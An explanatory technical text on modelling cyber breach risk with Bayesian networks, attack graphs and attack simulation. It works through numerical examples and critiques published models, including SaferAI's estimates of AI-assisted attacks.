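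Converting a tree into a Bayesian network does not by itself add dependence between components. Root nodes have no parents, so they are independent, and the network gives the same answer as the tree until somebody adds a shared cause. Attack trees have the same limitation. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (Sridar, 2025) converts an attack tree for a car's infotainment system into a network whose roots are the threats at the ends of the tree's branches. The roots' probabilities come from rescaled DREAD scores, which include the damage and the number of affected users as well as how easy an attack is. A threat could therefore receive a high probability partly because it would do a lot of harm.

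The beta factor model is a small Bayesian network with one root, the shared cause, and an arrow from it to every component. If a component fails with probability q, the shared cause occurs with probability βq. Each component's table gives a failure probability of 100% if the shared cause occurs and approximately (1 − β)q if it doesn't.

The identity provider example has the same structure, with 90% in place of 100%. As in the example with skilled attackers, a β that fits two controls is therefore too pessimistic when there are many. With ten controls, it gives a 1.6% chance that all fail, but the correct figure is 0.7%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several failure models in this way, setting them to agree on every pair of components so that they differ only for larger groups. It also notes that the beta factor is still the default in standards such as IEC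 61508, which covers the safety of electronic systems.

### Filling in the tables

Each additional parent with two states doubles the number of rows in a conditional probability table, so if a control has ten such parents as possible causes of failure, its table has 1,024 rows. No expert can give sensible estimates for that many combinations, most of which have never occurred. Tables for large systems also exceed a computer's memory, so Zheng, Yao and Chen (2022) developed a way to compress them, described in *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems*.

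Noisy-OR replaces the table with one number for each cause. This number, c, is the probability that the cause would make the control fail if it were the only one present. A further number, the leak, covers failures from causes that are not in the network. The control survives only if it survives every cause that is present, so

P(control fails) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − c1) × … × (1 − cn)

where the product includes only the causes present. Ten causes now need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The last row of the firewall's table follows this rule. The firewall survives everyday failures 9 times in 10, an intruder in the provider 1 time in 9, and a wrong rule 1 time in 2. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of surviving all three, and therefore a 95% chance of failure.

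Noisy-OR introduces a new independence assumption, that each cause has its own separate chance to break the control. Causes that work together violate it. Suppose a login check asks for a password and a code sent to a phone. An attacker who has stolen only the password gets in 5% of the time, and so does one who can only intercept the codes. Noisy-OR gives 9.75% for an attacker who can do both, but the true figure is close to 100%. Noisy-OR can also overestimate the probability of failure. Portinale and Bobbio suppose that a voltage surge from one power supply destroys a processor with probability two thirds, and calculate that surges from two supplies do so with probability 89%. That figure is too high if a processor that survives the first surge is probably a sturdy one.

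The position of the leak also matters. Portinale and Bobbio attach it to the failure of the whole system, to represent a common cause that the analyst has missed. In the example with three controls, a leak of 0.1% attached to the breach raises the chance of breach from 1.56% to 1.65%. Attaching the same leak to each control instead raises it by less than 0.01 percentage points, because the missed causes are then independent in the network. An analyst who adds leaks only to individual controls therefore makes almost no allowance for missed common causes.

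Some of the numbers can come from tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes Bayesian networks for deciding when an AI model is too risky, suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert's 90% failure rate for controls under a compromised provider counts as nine failures in ten observations. Testers then take over a copy of the provider ten times, and a control fails six times. The combined estimate is 15 failures in 20, or 75%. If the 75% rate applies to all three controls, the chance that they all fail falls from 1.56% to 0.94%.

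Such tests are efficient because the testers create the rare condition on purpose. An intruder takes over the provider in only 2% of campaigns, so the company would need about 500 real campaigns to see it happen ten times. However, the tests cannot measure how often a takeover happens, and the breach estimate is nearly proportional to that rate.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot directly represent feedback loops (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). For example, an attacker who gets past the firewall might steal a login, use it to take over the identity provider, and then use the provider to open the firewall further. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each stage of the attack, which adds more probability tables to fill in.

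### SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, published one of the most detailed sets of Bayesian networks for cyberattacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, it divides the attack into up to 14 steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

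The root of each network is an AI system's benchmark score, defined as the hardest task the system can complete. Some estimates depend on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and others on BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The score is a common cause on the attacker's side because a more capable AI system can help with many steps of an attack.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the score affects each part of one of nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. AI systems have since become far more capable.

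### When SaferAI's simplifications hold

Using the benchmark score as a common parent works well if attackers differ mainly in which AI system they have. Suppose half of the attackers use a strong system that completes each of ten steps with probability 95%, and the other half use a weak one that completes each step with probability 65%. The strong system completes the whole attack 59.9% of the time and the weak one 1.3%, so the average is 30.6%. An analyst who averaged the step probabilities first would get 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. SaferAI's published results avoid this mistake because each calculation uses a fixed score.

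Even when the score is fixed, some attackers still succeed at step after step because of other differences, such as the skill of the people using the AI system and the weaknesses of the particular target. SaferAI reduces these differences by modeling one class of attacker and one class of target at a time. To account for those that remain, the models condition each step on the success of the previous one.

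Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier ones because an attack fails if any step fails, but that reason is not sufficient. Suppose the gap between 95% and 65% comes from human skill, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Across all attackers, the first step succeeds 80% of the time, and a step succeeds 82.8% of the time if the one before it did. For a ten-step attack, multiplying 0.8 by 0.828 nine times gives 14.7%, less than half the correct 30.6%. Attackers who have completed nine steps are nearly all skilled and complete the tenth 94% of the time, but the calculation uses 82.8% because it takes into account only their success at the ninth.

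The shortcut is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier steps give no further information once the latest is known. In practice, an expert who pictures an attacker who has already succeeded at every earlier step will give the right conditional probability, even if the question mentions only the last one. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", which suggests this reading. But the catalog's steps don't always happen in a fixed order, and an attacker may repeat some of them, so "the previous step" can be ambiguous.

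Murray and colleagues concede that their networks cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another did. A defender who has detected an intruder at one step therefore cannot use the networks to reason backward, as in the identity provider example. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the networks treat every step as either succeeding or failing, whereas a real intruder might get in but leave traces that make later steps harder.

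Some steps can succeed by any of several methods, and the models assume that these methods succeed or fail independently. Under that assumption, two methods that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works. If both work against the same poorly defended targets, the chance could be as low as 50%. This error overstates the attacker's chances, while the error in the sequence of steps understates them. The methodology paper handles one kind of overlap correctly, because when two routes share a step, it calculates that step only once. For simplicity, it sets the leak, which is the probability of success by an unlisted route, to zero.

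The models also do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and their success rate, according to the methodology paper. The number of attackers probably grows when attacks become more likely to succeed. Suppose a new AI tool is equally likely to prove good or bad for attackers. If it is good, 300 attackers try once each and 15% succeed. If it is bad, 100 try and 5% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 25, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 20. SaferAI captures some of this effect by taking all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so an expert who expects AI to help attackers a great deal can raise every factor together.

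Jackson and colleagues, including several of SaferAI's researchers, later wrote that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. For example, they say an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. But modeling every dependence requires many more estimates, since 5 parameters have 10 pairs and 10 parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling the dependences. The best compromise is probably to add a few common parents for the causes most likely to affect many steps, such as attacker skill.

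None of the nine scenarios is an attack on an AI developer, although SaferAI took its attacker classes from a RAND report on protecting model weights. The models also have no nodes for a particular target's identity provider or other shared systems. Murray and colleagues considered building each model around one representative network, but rejected the idea because it would not reflect the variety of real targets, data on specific networks were too sparse, and experts would have to supply too many estimates. An AI developer modeling its own network does not need to represent that variety, and it can collect some of the missing data by testing its own controls.

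## Bayesian attack graphs

A company can learn much of its own network's structure by scanning its machines and reading its firewall rules. A Bayesian attack graph turns that information into a Bayesian network. Its variables are the footholds an attacker can gain, such as a user account on the file server or full control of the database. Its arrows are exploits that take the attacker from one foothold to the next.

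### From a network scan to a graph

The software that builds the graph needs a vulnerability scanner's list of known flaws on each machine, a list of the connections the network permits, and rules that state what each exploit requires and what it gives the attacker. One rule might be that a certain flaw in a remote login program gives a user account to anyone who can connect to the program. The software starts with an attacker on the internet, applies every rule whose requirements the attacker meets, records the access gained, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

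Security teams used to trace attack routes by hand, which was slow and depended heavily on their skill (Frigault, 2010, *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*). *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) built graphs automatically from firewall settings and vulnerability data. MulVAL writes the network's configuration and the attack rules as logical statements and derives the routes from them. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) gives a graph to AI agents that carry out penetration tests, and the agents extend it as they explore.

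Early attack graphs had a node for every possible state of the whole network. Ten footholds that an attacker may or may not hold give 1,024 states, so this approach worked only for very small networks. Later graphs have one node for each foothold and assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a foothold once gained. The order of the exploits then doesn't matter, and the graph stays much smaller. However, Frigault notes that the graph cannot include some attacks that disable a service or remove a flaw. It also leaves out defenders who find an intruder and take back a machine.

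Attack graphs can be large even for small networks. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, scanned three realistic test networks and built their attack graphs with MulVAL. A network of 10 machines produced 1,053 nodes, and two networks of 15 machines produced 2,234 and 2,341. About half the nodes in a typical graph of this kind are facts about the configuration, such as which programs a machine runs.

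### Adding probabilities

An ordinary attack graph shows which routes exist but not how likely an attacker is to complete them. *Network vulnerability assessment using Bayesian networks* (Liu and Man, 2005) turned the graph into a Bayesian network and used it to calculate probabilities. In 2008, Marcel Frigault and Lingyu Wang proposed using the conditional probability tables to represent how success with one exploit changes the chance of success with another. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) combined automatic graph building with rules for filling in the tables and a method for choosing controls.

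Their rules distinguish two kinds of node. At an AND node, the attacker needs every parent foothold and must succeed with the exploit from each one. At an OR node, one parent and one successful exploit are enough. If e1 to en are the success probabilities of the exploits from the parents the attacker holds, then

P(AND node) = e1 × … × en, if the attacker holds every parent, and 0 otherwise

P(OR node) = 1 − (1 − e1) × … × (1 − en) if the attacker holds at least one parent, and 0 otherwise.

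The OR rule is noisy-OR without a leak. Both rules assume that the exploits succeed or fail independently once the attacker holds the parent footholds. Ignoring dependence causes errors in opposite directions at the two kinds of node, because an AND node resembles layered controls and an OR node resembles controls side by side.

### Two routes to one server

Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate the method with a server that has two flaws. An attacker is present with probability 70%. If present, the attacker succeeds with the flaw in the file transfer program with probability 85% and with the flaw in the remote login program with probability 70%. The first foothold leads to full control of the server with probability 65%, and the second always does. Either route is enough, so the target is an OR node:

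P(full control) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.65) = 0.606

Treating the footholds as independent gives too high a result because it includes impossible cases in which the attacker is present on one route and absent from the other. The footholds have separate probabilities of 59.5% and 49%, so this method gives 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.595 × 0.65, or 0.687.

If the attacker needed both footholds, the same mistake would make the server look safer than it is:

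| | Correct | Routes treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Full control, either route is enough | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Attacker gains both footholds | 41.7% | 29.2% |
| Full control, both footholds needed | 27.1% | 19.0% |

The last row is lower than the one above it because the final exploit from the first foothold still works only 65% of the time. The overstatement factor is 1.43 in both rows.

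In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) argue that the starting node's probability should be 100%, not 70%, because the node represents only the attacker's control of their own machine. The results then apply to a single attack campaign, and the attacker takes over the server in 86.6% of campaigns. The two routes in this example are independent once an attacker is certainly present, because all the dependence between them came from not knowing whether there was one.

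Differences in attackers' skill would make the routes dependent again, but Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that all attackers have the same skills and preferences. They also recommend speeding up the calculation by giving each route its own copy of the starting node, even if that node's probability is below 100%. That is harmless at 100%, but at 70% the copies would be independent and the calculation would give an incorrect answer of 68.7%.

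The OR rule also implies that the attacker tries every available route. *Security Optimization of Dynamic Networks with Probabilistic Graph Modeling and Linear Programming* (Almohri, Watson and colleagues, 2015) instead assigns a probability to each step the attacker might choose. If the attacker in the example picked one of the two routes at random and gave up if it failed, the chance of full control would be 43.8% rather than 60.6%.

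### Updating the graph after an alert

If the company discovers that an attacker controls the server, it can use Bayes' theorem to work out how the attacker probably got in. The remote login foothold always leads to full control, so its probability rises from 49% to 1 × 0.49 / 0.606, or 81%.

The published result is correct partly by luck. The calculation finds the chance of full control given one foothold by averaging over the other foothold, using that foothold's overall probability. But an attacker who holds one foothold is certainly present, and is therefore more likely to hold the other. The error makes no difference for the remote login foothold, which leads to full control whether or not the attacker also holds the other. For the file transfer foothold, the same method gives 81% instead of the correct 88%.

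A more serious problem arises with several pieces of evidence, which Poolsappasit and colleagues describe as "mutually independent". Suppose the company detects the attacker at both footholds and asks whether an attacker is present. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of the two footholds in the denominator:

0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70 / (0.595 × 0.49) = 1.43

A probability cannot exceed 1. The numerator is correct, because the footholds are independent once an attacker is present, but the denominator should be the joint probability of both footholds, 0.417. The answer is then exactly 1, which is correct because nobody can gain a foothold without being present. The product rule understates the joint probability by a factor of 1.43, so the incorrect formula overstates the answer by the same factor. In a larger graph, the inflated result might still be below 1, and the analyst might not notice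 the error.

These calculations also treat each alert as proof of a compromise. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) describes how to avoid this by adding a separate node for the alert, with the foothold as its parent. Suppose an attacker gains a particular foothold in 2% of campaigns, and the detector raises an alert in 90% of those campaigns and in 5% of the others. An alert then raises the probability of a compromise to only 27%.

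The 2016 paper also shows how a company could use the graph during an attack. In its example of a small company, the database server has a 79.9% chance of compromise, which rises to 84.8% after a reliable alert on the mail server. If the company then patches the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database, the chance falls to 24.2%.

### Controls as nodes

Poolsappasit and colleagues add each control as a node with an arrow to the foothold it protects. The foothold's table then has one set of rows for when the control is on and another for when it is off. In the two-route example, they add local access control to the server:

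| Footholds the attacker holds | Full control, control off | Full control, control on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 50% |
| File transfer only | 65% | 65% |
| Remote login only | 100% | 75% |

With these figures, the control cuts the attacker's chance of taking over the server from 60.6% to 37.9%. But the table implies that an attacker with both footholds is less likely to succeed than an attacker with only one, which makes little sense when either is enough. Applying the OR rule to the 65% and 75% gives 91% for an attacker with both, and the control then reduces the chance of takeover only to 55.1%. The percentages with the control on are subjective estimates, so an analyst should at least check that extra footholds never lower the attacker's chance of success.

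A company can use a Bayesian attack graph to compare sets of controls by cost and expected loss. Poolsappasit and colleagues consider 13 possible controls for a test network of eight machines. They search the 8,192 possible sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

In this model, the company sets each control to on or off, so an intruder cannot switch off several at once. To include an intruder who does so by taking over the identity provider, the analyst has to add that takeover as a separate foothold and make it a parent of every control the intruder could then turn off.

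### Cycles

Attack graphs often contain cycles, which Bayesian networks do not allow. In one of Matthews and colleagues' examples, an attacker can infect a workstation through a malicious website and use it to attack the company's web server. An attacker who takes over the web server first can use it to infect the workstation.

Poolsappasit and colleagues drop cycles because returning to a foothold gives the attacker nothing new, but that doesn't always tell the analyst which arrow to delete. Wang, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, distinguish cycles by how an attacker can enter them. If an attacker can never enter the cycle, the analyst can ignore it. If there is only one way in, the analyst can delete the arrow back to the entry point. The workstation and web server form a cycle with two ways in, so deleting either arrow would remove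 a route that some attackers use to reach a machine for the first time.

Wang and colleagues handle such cycles by calculating each foothold's probability separately. For each calculation, they temporarily remove the arrows leaving that foothold, so that an attacker cannot pass through it and return, and is counted only on first arrival. Matthews and colleagues use a similar principle, but their algorithm leaves the graph intact, which makes the routes easier for staff to follow.

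### How large a graph a computer can handle

The most direct way to calculate a probability is to list every combination of footholds. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that this would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory for a graph with only 40 nodes. Variable elimination, the method Liu and Man used, removes the nodes one at a time and keeps a table of how each removal affects the neighboring nodes. The computation required depends mainly on the size of the largest table, so a good removal order can save a great deal of time. The junction tree method stores the intermediate results and reuses them for every foothold, whereas variable elimination starts again each time.

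Both methods are exact, but they can need too much memory on densely connected graphs. In the 2016 study, which used a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the junction tree worked only up to 120 nodes when each node had at most three parents, and up to 80 nodes with at most four. The study therefore tested loopy belief propagation, an approximate method in which neighboring nodes exchange information repeatedly until their probabilities settle. If there is more than one path between two nodes, information can return to where it started and be counted as new evidence, so the result may be wrong.

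| Method | Graph | Time for all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Variable elimination, order not optimized | 130 nodes, at most two parents each | almost 1,000 seconds |
| Junction tree | same | under 1 second |
| Loopy belief propagation | 3,000 nodes | about 60 seconds |
| Matthews and colleagues' algorithm | 6,000 nodes, all in cycles except configuration facts | about 10 minutes |
| Matthews and colleagues' algorithm | 15,000 nodes, same | about 155 minutes |

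(The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little.)

Probabilities are easier to compute when the network is divided into sections. With sections of ten nodes each, the junction tree method handled graphs of up to 1,000 nodes and recalculated the probabilities after an alert in less than a second. All these speed tests used artificial graphs, and in 2016 there was no public collection of real ones.

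Node counts are also hard to convert into machine counts. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect a few hundred nodes to cover a company with thousands of machines, because they merge similar machines into one node. Matthews and colleagues estimate that 15,000 nodes would cover at least 750 machines with five flaws each. But their own scans produced between 105 and 156 nodes per machine, and at that rate 15,000 nodes would cover only about 100 to 140 machines.

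The approximate methods are accurate enough for deciding which flaws to fix first. In the 2016 tests, the typical error of loopy belief propagation was usually below 3 percentage points. Matthews and colleagues' algorithm, which treats a node's parents as independent, had an average error of 1.1 points on small graphs. In one part of their example network, however, this assumption gives 78.0% instead of the correct 71.0%.

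Such errors could matter more for a well-defended company. If the true chance of breach is 0.1%, an error of one percentage point would make the estimate useless. Errors for rare events are probably smaller than that, but the studies did not report errors as a proportion of the true probability. An analyst estimating a rare breach should therefore use an exact method where possible, perhaps on a smaller graph of the routes to the most important target.

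### Severity scores are not probabilities

Even an exact method needs a success probability for every exploit, and most studies take it from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. If two flaws are equally easy to exploit, dividing their scores by ten therefore gives exploits of the more damaging one a higher probability of success. DREAD scores have the same problem.

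Neagu, Sterian and Irofti (2026), in *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation*, still divide the score by ten. They admit this is "not ideal" but consider it good enough for comparing how networks of hijacked computers spread under different strategies. The method is a much weaker basis for estimating a company's chance of breach.

Poolsappasit and colleagues use only the part of the score that measures ease of exploitation. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. For a flaw that is simple to exploit over the internet without a login, their formula gives a probability of almost exactly 100%. Muñoz-González and colleagues lower such values to 95%, because certain success would mean the attacker already has the next foothold. Matthews and colleagues use only the rating for how complicated the attack is, which gives 71% for the same flaw. For a chain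 of three such flaws, the attacker's chance of success ranges from 36% to nearly 100%, depending only on the formula.

Wang and colleagues define the probability that the graph needs more clearly, as the proportion of attackers who can and will carry out the exploit once they meet its requirements. Independence is doubtful under this definition, because the attackers who can carry out one exploit may be largely the same ones who can carry out another. Wang and colleagues assume independence and leave removing that assumption to future work.

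EPSS, the best-known exploit-prediction system, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. This is different from the probability that an exploit in the graph will succeed. A flaw in an obscure product may have a very low score because few attackers bother with it, yet an intruder already inside a network that uses the product might exploit it easily. Conversely, attackers may try a popular exploit against millions of machines and succeed on very few. The score can still help a company decide what to patch first.

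A better source is a test in which attackers of known ability try the exploit on a copy of the system. The company can then use a separate set of probabilities for each type of attacker, as Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest, and average the resulting chances of breach, as in the example with ordinary and skilled attackers. For exploits it cannot test, it should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values.

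### The same flaw on many machines

Companies often run the same software on many machines, so a single flaw can appear in many places in the graph. Mell, Shook and Harang (2017), in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, point out that an attacker who can exploit a flaw on one machine can probably exploit it on another. Most Bayesian attack graphs still treat each copy of the flaw as independent. Muñoz-González and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

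Suppose 20% of attackers can exploit a certain flaw, and those who can always succeed. If an attacker must get through three machines in a row with this flaw, treating the exploits as independent gives a 0.8% chance of success, but the true figure is 20%. If the attacker needs to compromise only one of ten such machines, independence gives 89%, but the true figure is still 20%. Assuming independence therefore makes layered defenses look stronger than they are and overstates the risk from having many exposed machines.

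Wang and colleagues' example network has the second problem. An attacker can reach its database server directly or through a file server, and both routes use the same two exploits. Treating each use as independent gives the attacker an 87.1% chance of getting a user account on the database server. If each exploit either works everywhere or nowhere, the chance is only 72%, because an exploit that fails on the direct route also fails on the route through the file server. Full control requires a final exploit that works 10% of the time, so its probability is 7.2% instead of 8.7%.

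Mell and colleagues give all copies of the same flaw the same color. They measure the depth of the defenses as the smallest number of colors on any route to the target. A route through five machines with the same flaw has five steps but one color, so the depth is one and a single working exploit could be enough to reach the target. They measure width as the smallest number of colors the company would have to remove to block every route. Finding exact values is computationally hard, so they use faster approximations. The measures don't give the probability of a breach, but they also don't depend on doubtful estimates of how likely each exploit is to succeed.

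An analyst can calculate the chance of a breach by adding a node for whether the attacker can exploit the flaw at all and making it a parent of the node for each copy of the flaw. The copies can still behave differently. If the attacker can exploit the flaw in 20% of campaigns, and the exploit then works on each machine 95% of the time, the attacker gets through three machines in a row in 17% of campaigns. The exploit works on any given machine in 19% of campaigns, so the product rule gives 0.7%, and the overstatement factor is 25. The direct arrows between exploits that Frigault proposes can represent part of this effect, but the graph needs many of them when many machines have the same flaw.

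The same approach can cover flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Muñoz-González and colleagues leave these out, along with insiders and attacks that deceive staff, but suggest that an analyst could add an extra route to each foothold. If the extra routes are independent, they make almost no allowance for a shared cause, such as an unknown flaw in software that runs on every machine. Leaks attached to individual controls have the same limitation. A single node for each widely used product would account for a shared flaw, though its probability would have to be a rough estimate.

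These shared nodes make exact calculation harder because they connect distant parts of the network. If there are few of them, the analyst can calculate the graph's probabilities once for every combination of their states and average the results, weighted by how likely each combination is. One node for attacker skill with three levels requires three runs. Twenty shared flaws, each present or absent, would require about a million, so the analyst would do better to draw combinations at random.

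## Attack simulation on models of a company's systems

Attack simulation, which researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have developed since the early 2010s, also draws values at random and averages the results. The analyst builds a model of the company's machines, accounts, networks, data and controls. Software then works out which attacks are possible and simulates them many times to estimate how long an attacker would need to reach each target. KTH's *Attack Simulations for Defense* compares this to running many penetration tests in parallel on a digital copy of the system.

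A Bayesian attack graph usually starts from a scan for known flaws, so the network has to exist already. Attack simulation can start from a diagram of how the systems will connect, which lets a company compare designs before building anything. It also gives a distribution of the time to compromise, which is the time an attacker needs to complete a step, rather than a single probability for each foothold.

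### From CySeMoL to the Meta Attack Language

In 2013, Teodor Sommestad, Mathias Ekstedt and Hannes Holm published the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), which estimates the probability that attacks on a company's systems will succeed. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) explains that users only have to model their assets and the connections between them, because the tool already contains the theory of how attacks and defenses affect each other. For example, a user can draw a firewall between two networks without knowing which attacks it stops. *P2CySeMoL* (Holm, Shahzad and colleagues, 2015) presented a successor that could quickly calculate results for large models. The Swedish company foreseeti developed a similar commercial tool, securiCAD.

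These tools had a fixed library of attacks, so extending them to a new kind of system, such as a car, meant changing the tool itself. *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations* (Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt, 2018) separated the library from the tool by introducing the Meta Attack Language (MAL), a language for writing attack libraries. A library lists the types of asset in a field, the attack steps possible on each type, the defenses that block those steps, and the further steps that each successful step makes possible. An analyst uses the library to model a particular company's systems, and the software combines the model with the library to generate an attack graph.

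Researchers have since written libraries for vehicles, power systems and Amazon's cloud. One library converts 266 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog into attack steps. Another, coreLang, covers ordinary company IT. Katsikeas, Hacks and colleagues developed it over five months of weekly workshops with staff at foreseeti (*A probabilistic attack simulation language for the IT domain*, 2020). Reusing a library saves a lot of work, but an attack its writers forgot will be missing from the estimates of every company that uses it.

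### One simulation run

Suppose a company has a file server, a backup server and a directory (its identity provider) that holds the administrator accounts for both servers. An attacker with a foothold inside the network wants to control both servers and destroy the files and the backups together. The attacker can take over a server by exploiting a flaw in its software or by logging in as an administrator. Breaking into the directory gives the attacker an administrator login for both servers.

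The analyst assigns each of the three attack steps a probability distribution for how long it takes. In this example, exploiting either server's flaw takes 100 days on average, and breaking into the directory takes 200. All three times are exponentially distributed, so an attacker who hasn't yet completed a step has the same chance of completing it each day, however long they have been trying.

The software begins each run by drawing a time for each step. In the first run below, the file server's flaw takes 62 days, the backup server's flaw takes 140, and the directory takes 95. Each server is an OR step, because an attacker can get in through either the server's own flaw or the directory, so the software takes the shorter of the two times. The attacker controls the file server after 62 days, through its flaw, and the backup server after 95 days, through the directory. Control of both servers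 is an AND step, so the software takes the longer of these two times, 95 days. It records that result, draws new times and starts again.

| Run | File server flaw | Backup server flaw | Directory | File server falls | Backup server falls | Both have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 days | 140 days | 95 days | day 62 | day 95 | day 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 31 | 310 | day 9 | day 31 | day 31 |
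| 3 | 120 | 48 | 7 | day 7 | day 7 | day 7 |

In a larger graph, most steps become possible only after others. The software works outward from the entry point, adding each step's own time to the time when the attacker can begin it, much as a route planner finds the quickest way to every town on a map. Cycles cause no problem, because a route that returns to a step cannot reach it sooner than the first visit did.

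If the company's defenders would find and expel an intruder after 10 days, the chance of a breach is the share of runs in which both servers fall by then, which is 5.7% in this example. The calculation is fast enough for big companies, since a laptop can process 1,000 runs of a graph with half a million steps in under three minutes. But 1,000 runs are too few to estimate the chance of a rare breach. If the true chance were 0.1%, a set of 1,000 runs would contain one breach on average, and more than a third of such sets would contain none. With 100,000 runs, the typical error would be about a tenth of the true value.

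The rules for AND and OR also rest on assumptions that make the simulated attacker faster than many real ones. Taking the longest time at an AND step assumes that the attacker works on everything at once. The two flaws in the example take an average of 150 days to exploit in parallel, but a lone attacker who exploits one and then the other needs an average of 200. Taking the shortest time at an OR step assumes that the attacker tries every route at once or knows in advance which will be quickest. If there are ten separate routes that each take an average of 100 days, the simulated attacker gets in after an average of 10 days, while one who picks a route and sticks to it needs 100.

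### Dependence in the drawing

The simulation captures the dependence between the two servers without a separate estimate of their correlation. Each server is compromised within 10 days in 13.9% of runs. If the servers were independent, the chance of both being compromised in that time would be 1.9%. In the simulation it is 5.7%, because both servers depend on the same directory, and each run samples a single time for breaking into it that applies to both.

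If an analyst models a separate administrator account for each server, this dependence is lost. Each run then samples a separate time for each account, and the chance falls to 1.9%, the same as under the product rule. The flaws may need the opposite correction. If both servers run the same software, the model should sample a single time for developing the exploit and apply it to both.

| What the analyst draws | Each server falls within 10 days | Both do | Overstatement factor | Average time until both fall |
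|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, separate flaws | 13.9% | 1.9% | 1 | 100 days |
| One directory, separate flaws | 13.9% | 5.7% | 3.0 | 93 days |
| One directory, one shared flaw | 13.9% | 13.9% | 7.2 | 67 days |

The results for each server are the same in all three drawings, so comparing them with the company's experience would not show which drawing is right. The average time is not much help either, because drawing the directory once lowers it by only 7 days but triples the chance of a breach within 10 days. A company that wants to know the chance of a fast attack needs the whole distribution of times.

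The analyst can test a change to the network by changing the model. If the backup server has its own accounts and no longer accepts logins from the directory, the chance that both servers are compromised within 10 days drops from 5.7% to 1.3%, assuming the servers have separate flaws and the attacker has no other way to get the backup server's accounts.

The choice of library can also affect whether a model captures dependence. Katsikeas, Hacks and colleagues include a small example language with users, passwords and machines. Phishing a user takes 10 days on average and gives the attacker all of that user's passwords, so the machines they open become vulnerable together. Guessing a password takes 50 days on average, but the simulation draws this time separately for each machine. If a user has the same password on five machines, a real attacker who guesses it can get into all five, but the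 simulated attacker has to guess it five times.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) made similar simplifications in *The MAL Simulator*, where they modeled a test network of 37 virtual machines from an automatic inventory of their users, operating systems and network addresses. The inventory did not list vulnerabilities, so they gave each machine a vulnerability of its own and one user account. This was enough to train automated attackers and defenders. It would be a poor basis for estimating the chance that several machines are compromised together, because Windows machines often share the same flaws and administrators often have accounts on many machines.

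### Attacker skill and the source of the times

Attacker skill is harder to represent in the model because it isn't part of the company's systems. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) made it an input to an early model in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*. They define time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a component, and estimate it for four skill levels.

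An attacker may already have an exploit for one of the component's known flaws. If the component has v known flaws, the attacker has m exploits ready, and there are k known flaws in the world, the chance of this is

P(exploit ready) = 1 − e^(−vm/k).

McQueen and colleagues set k to 9,447, the number of entries in a vulnerability database at the time. They assume that a novice has 50 exploits and an expert has 450. If a component has ten known flaws, a novice has a 5% chance of having an exploit ready for at least one of them, and an expert has a 38% chance. An attacker with an exploit ready needs one working day on average to compromise the component. Otherwise, the attacker tries to find or write exploits for the known flaws, and each attempt takes 5.8 days on average. If that fails, or if the component has no known flaws, the attacker has to find a new flaw or wait for someone else to find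 one. This takes a novice 193 days on average and an expert 21.

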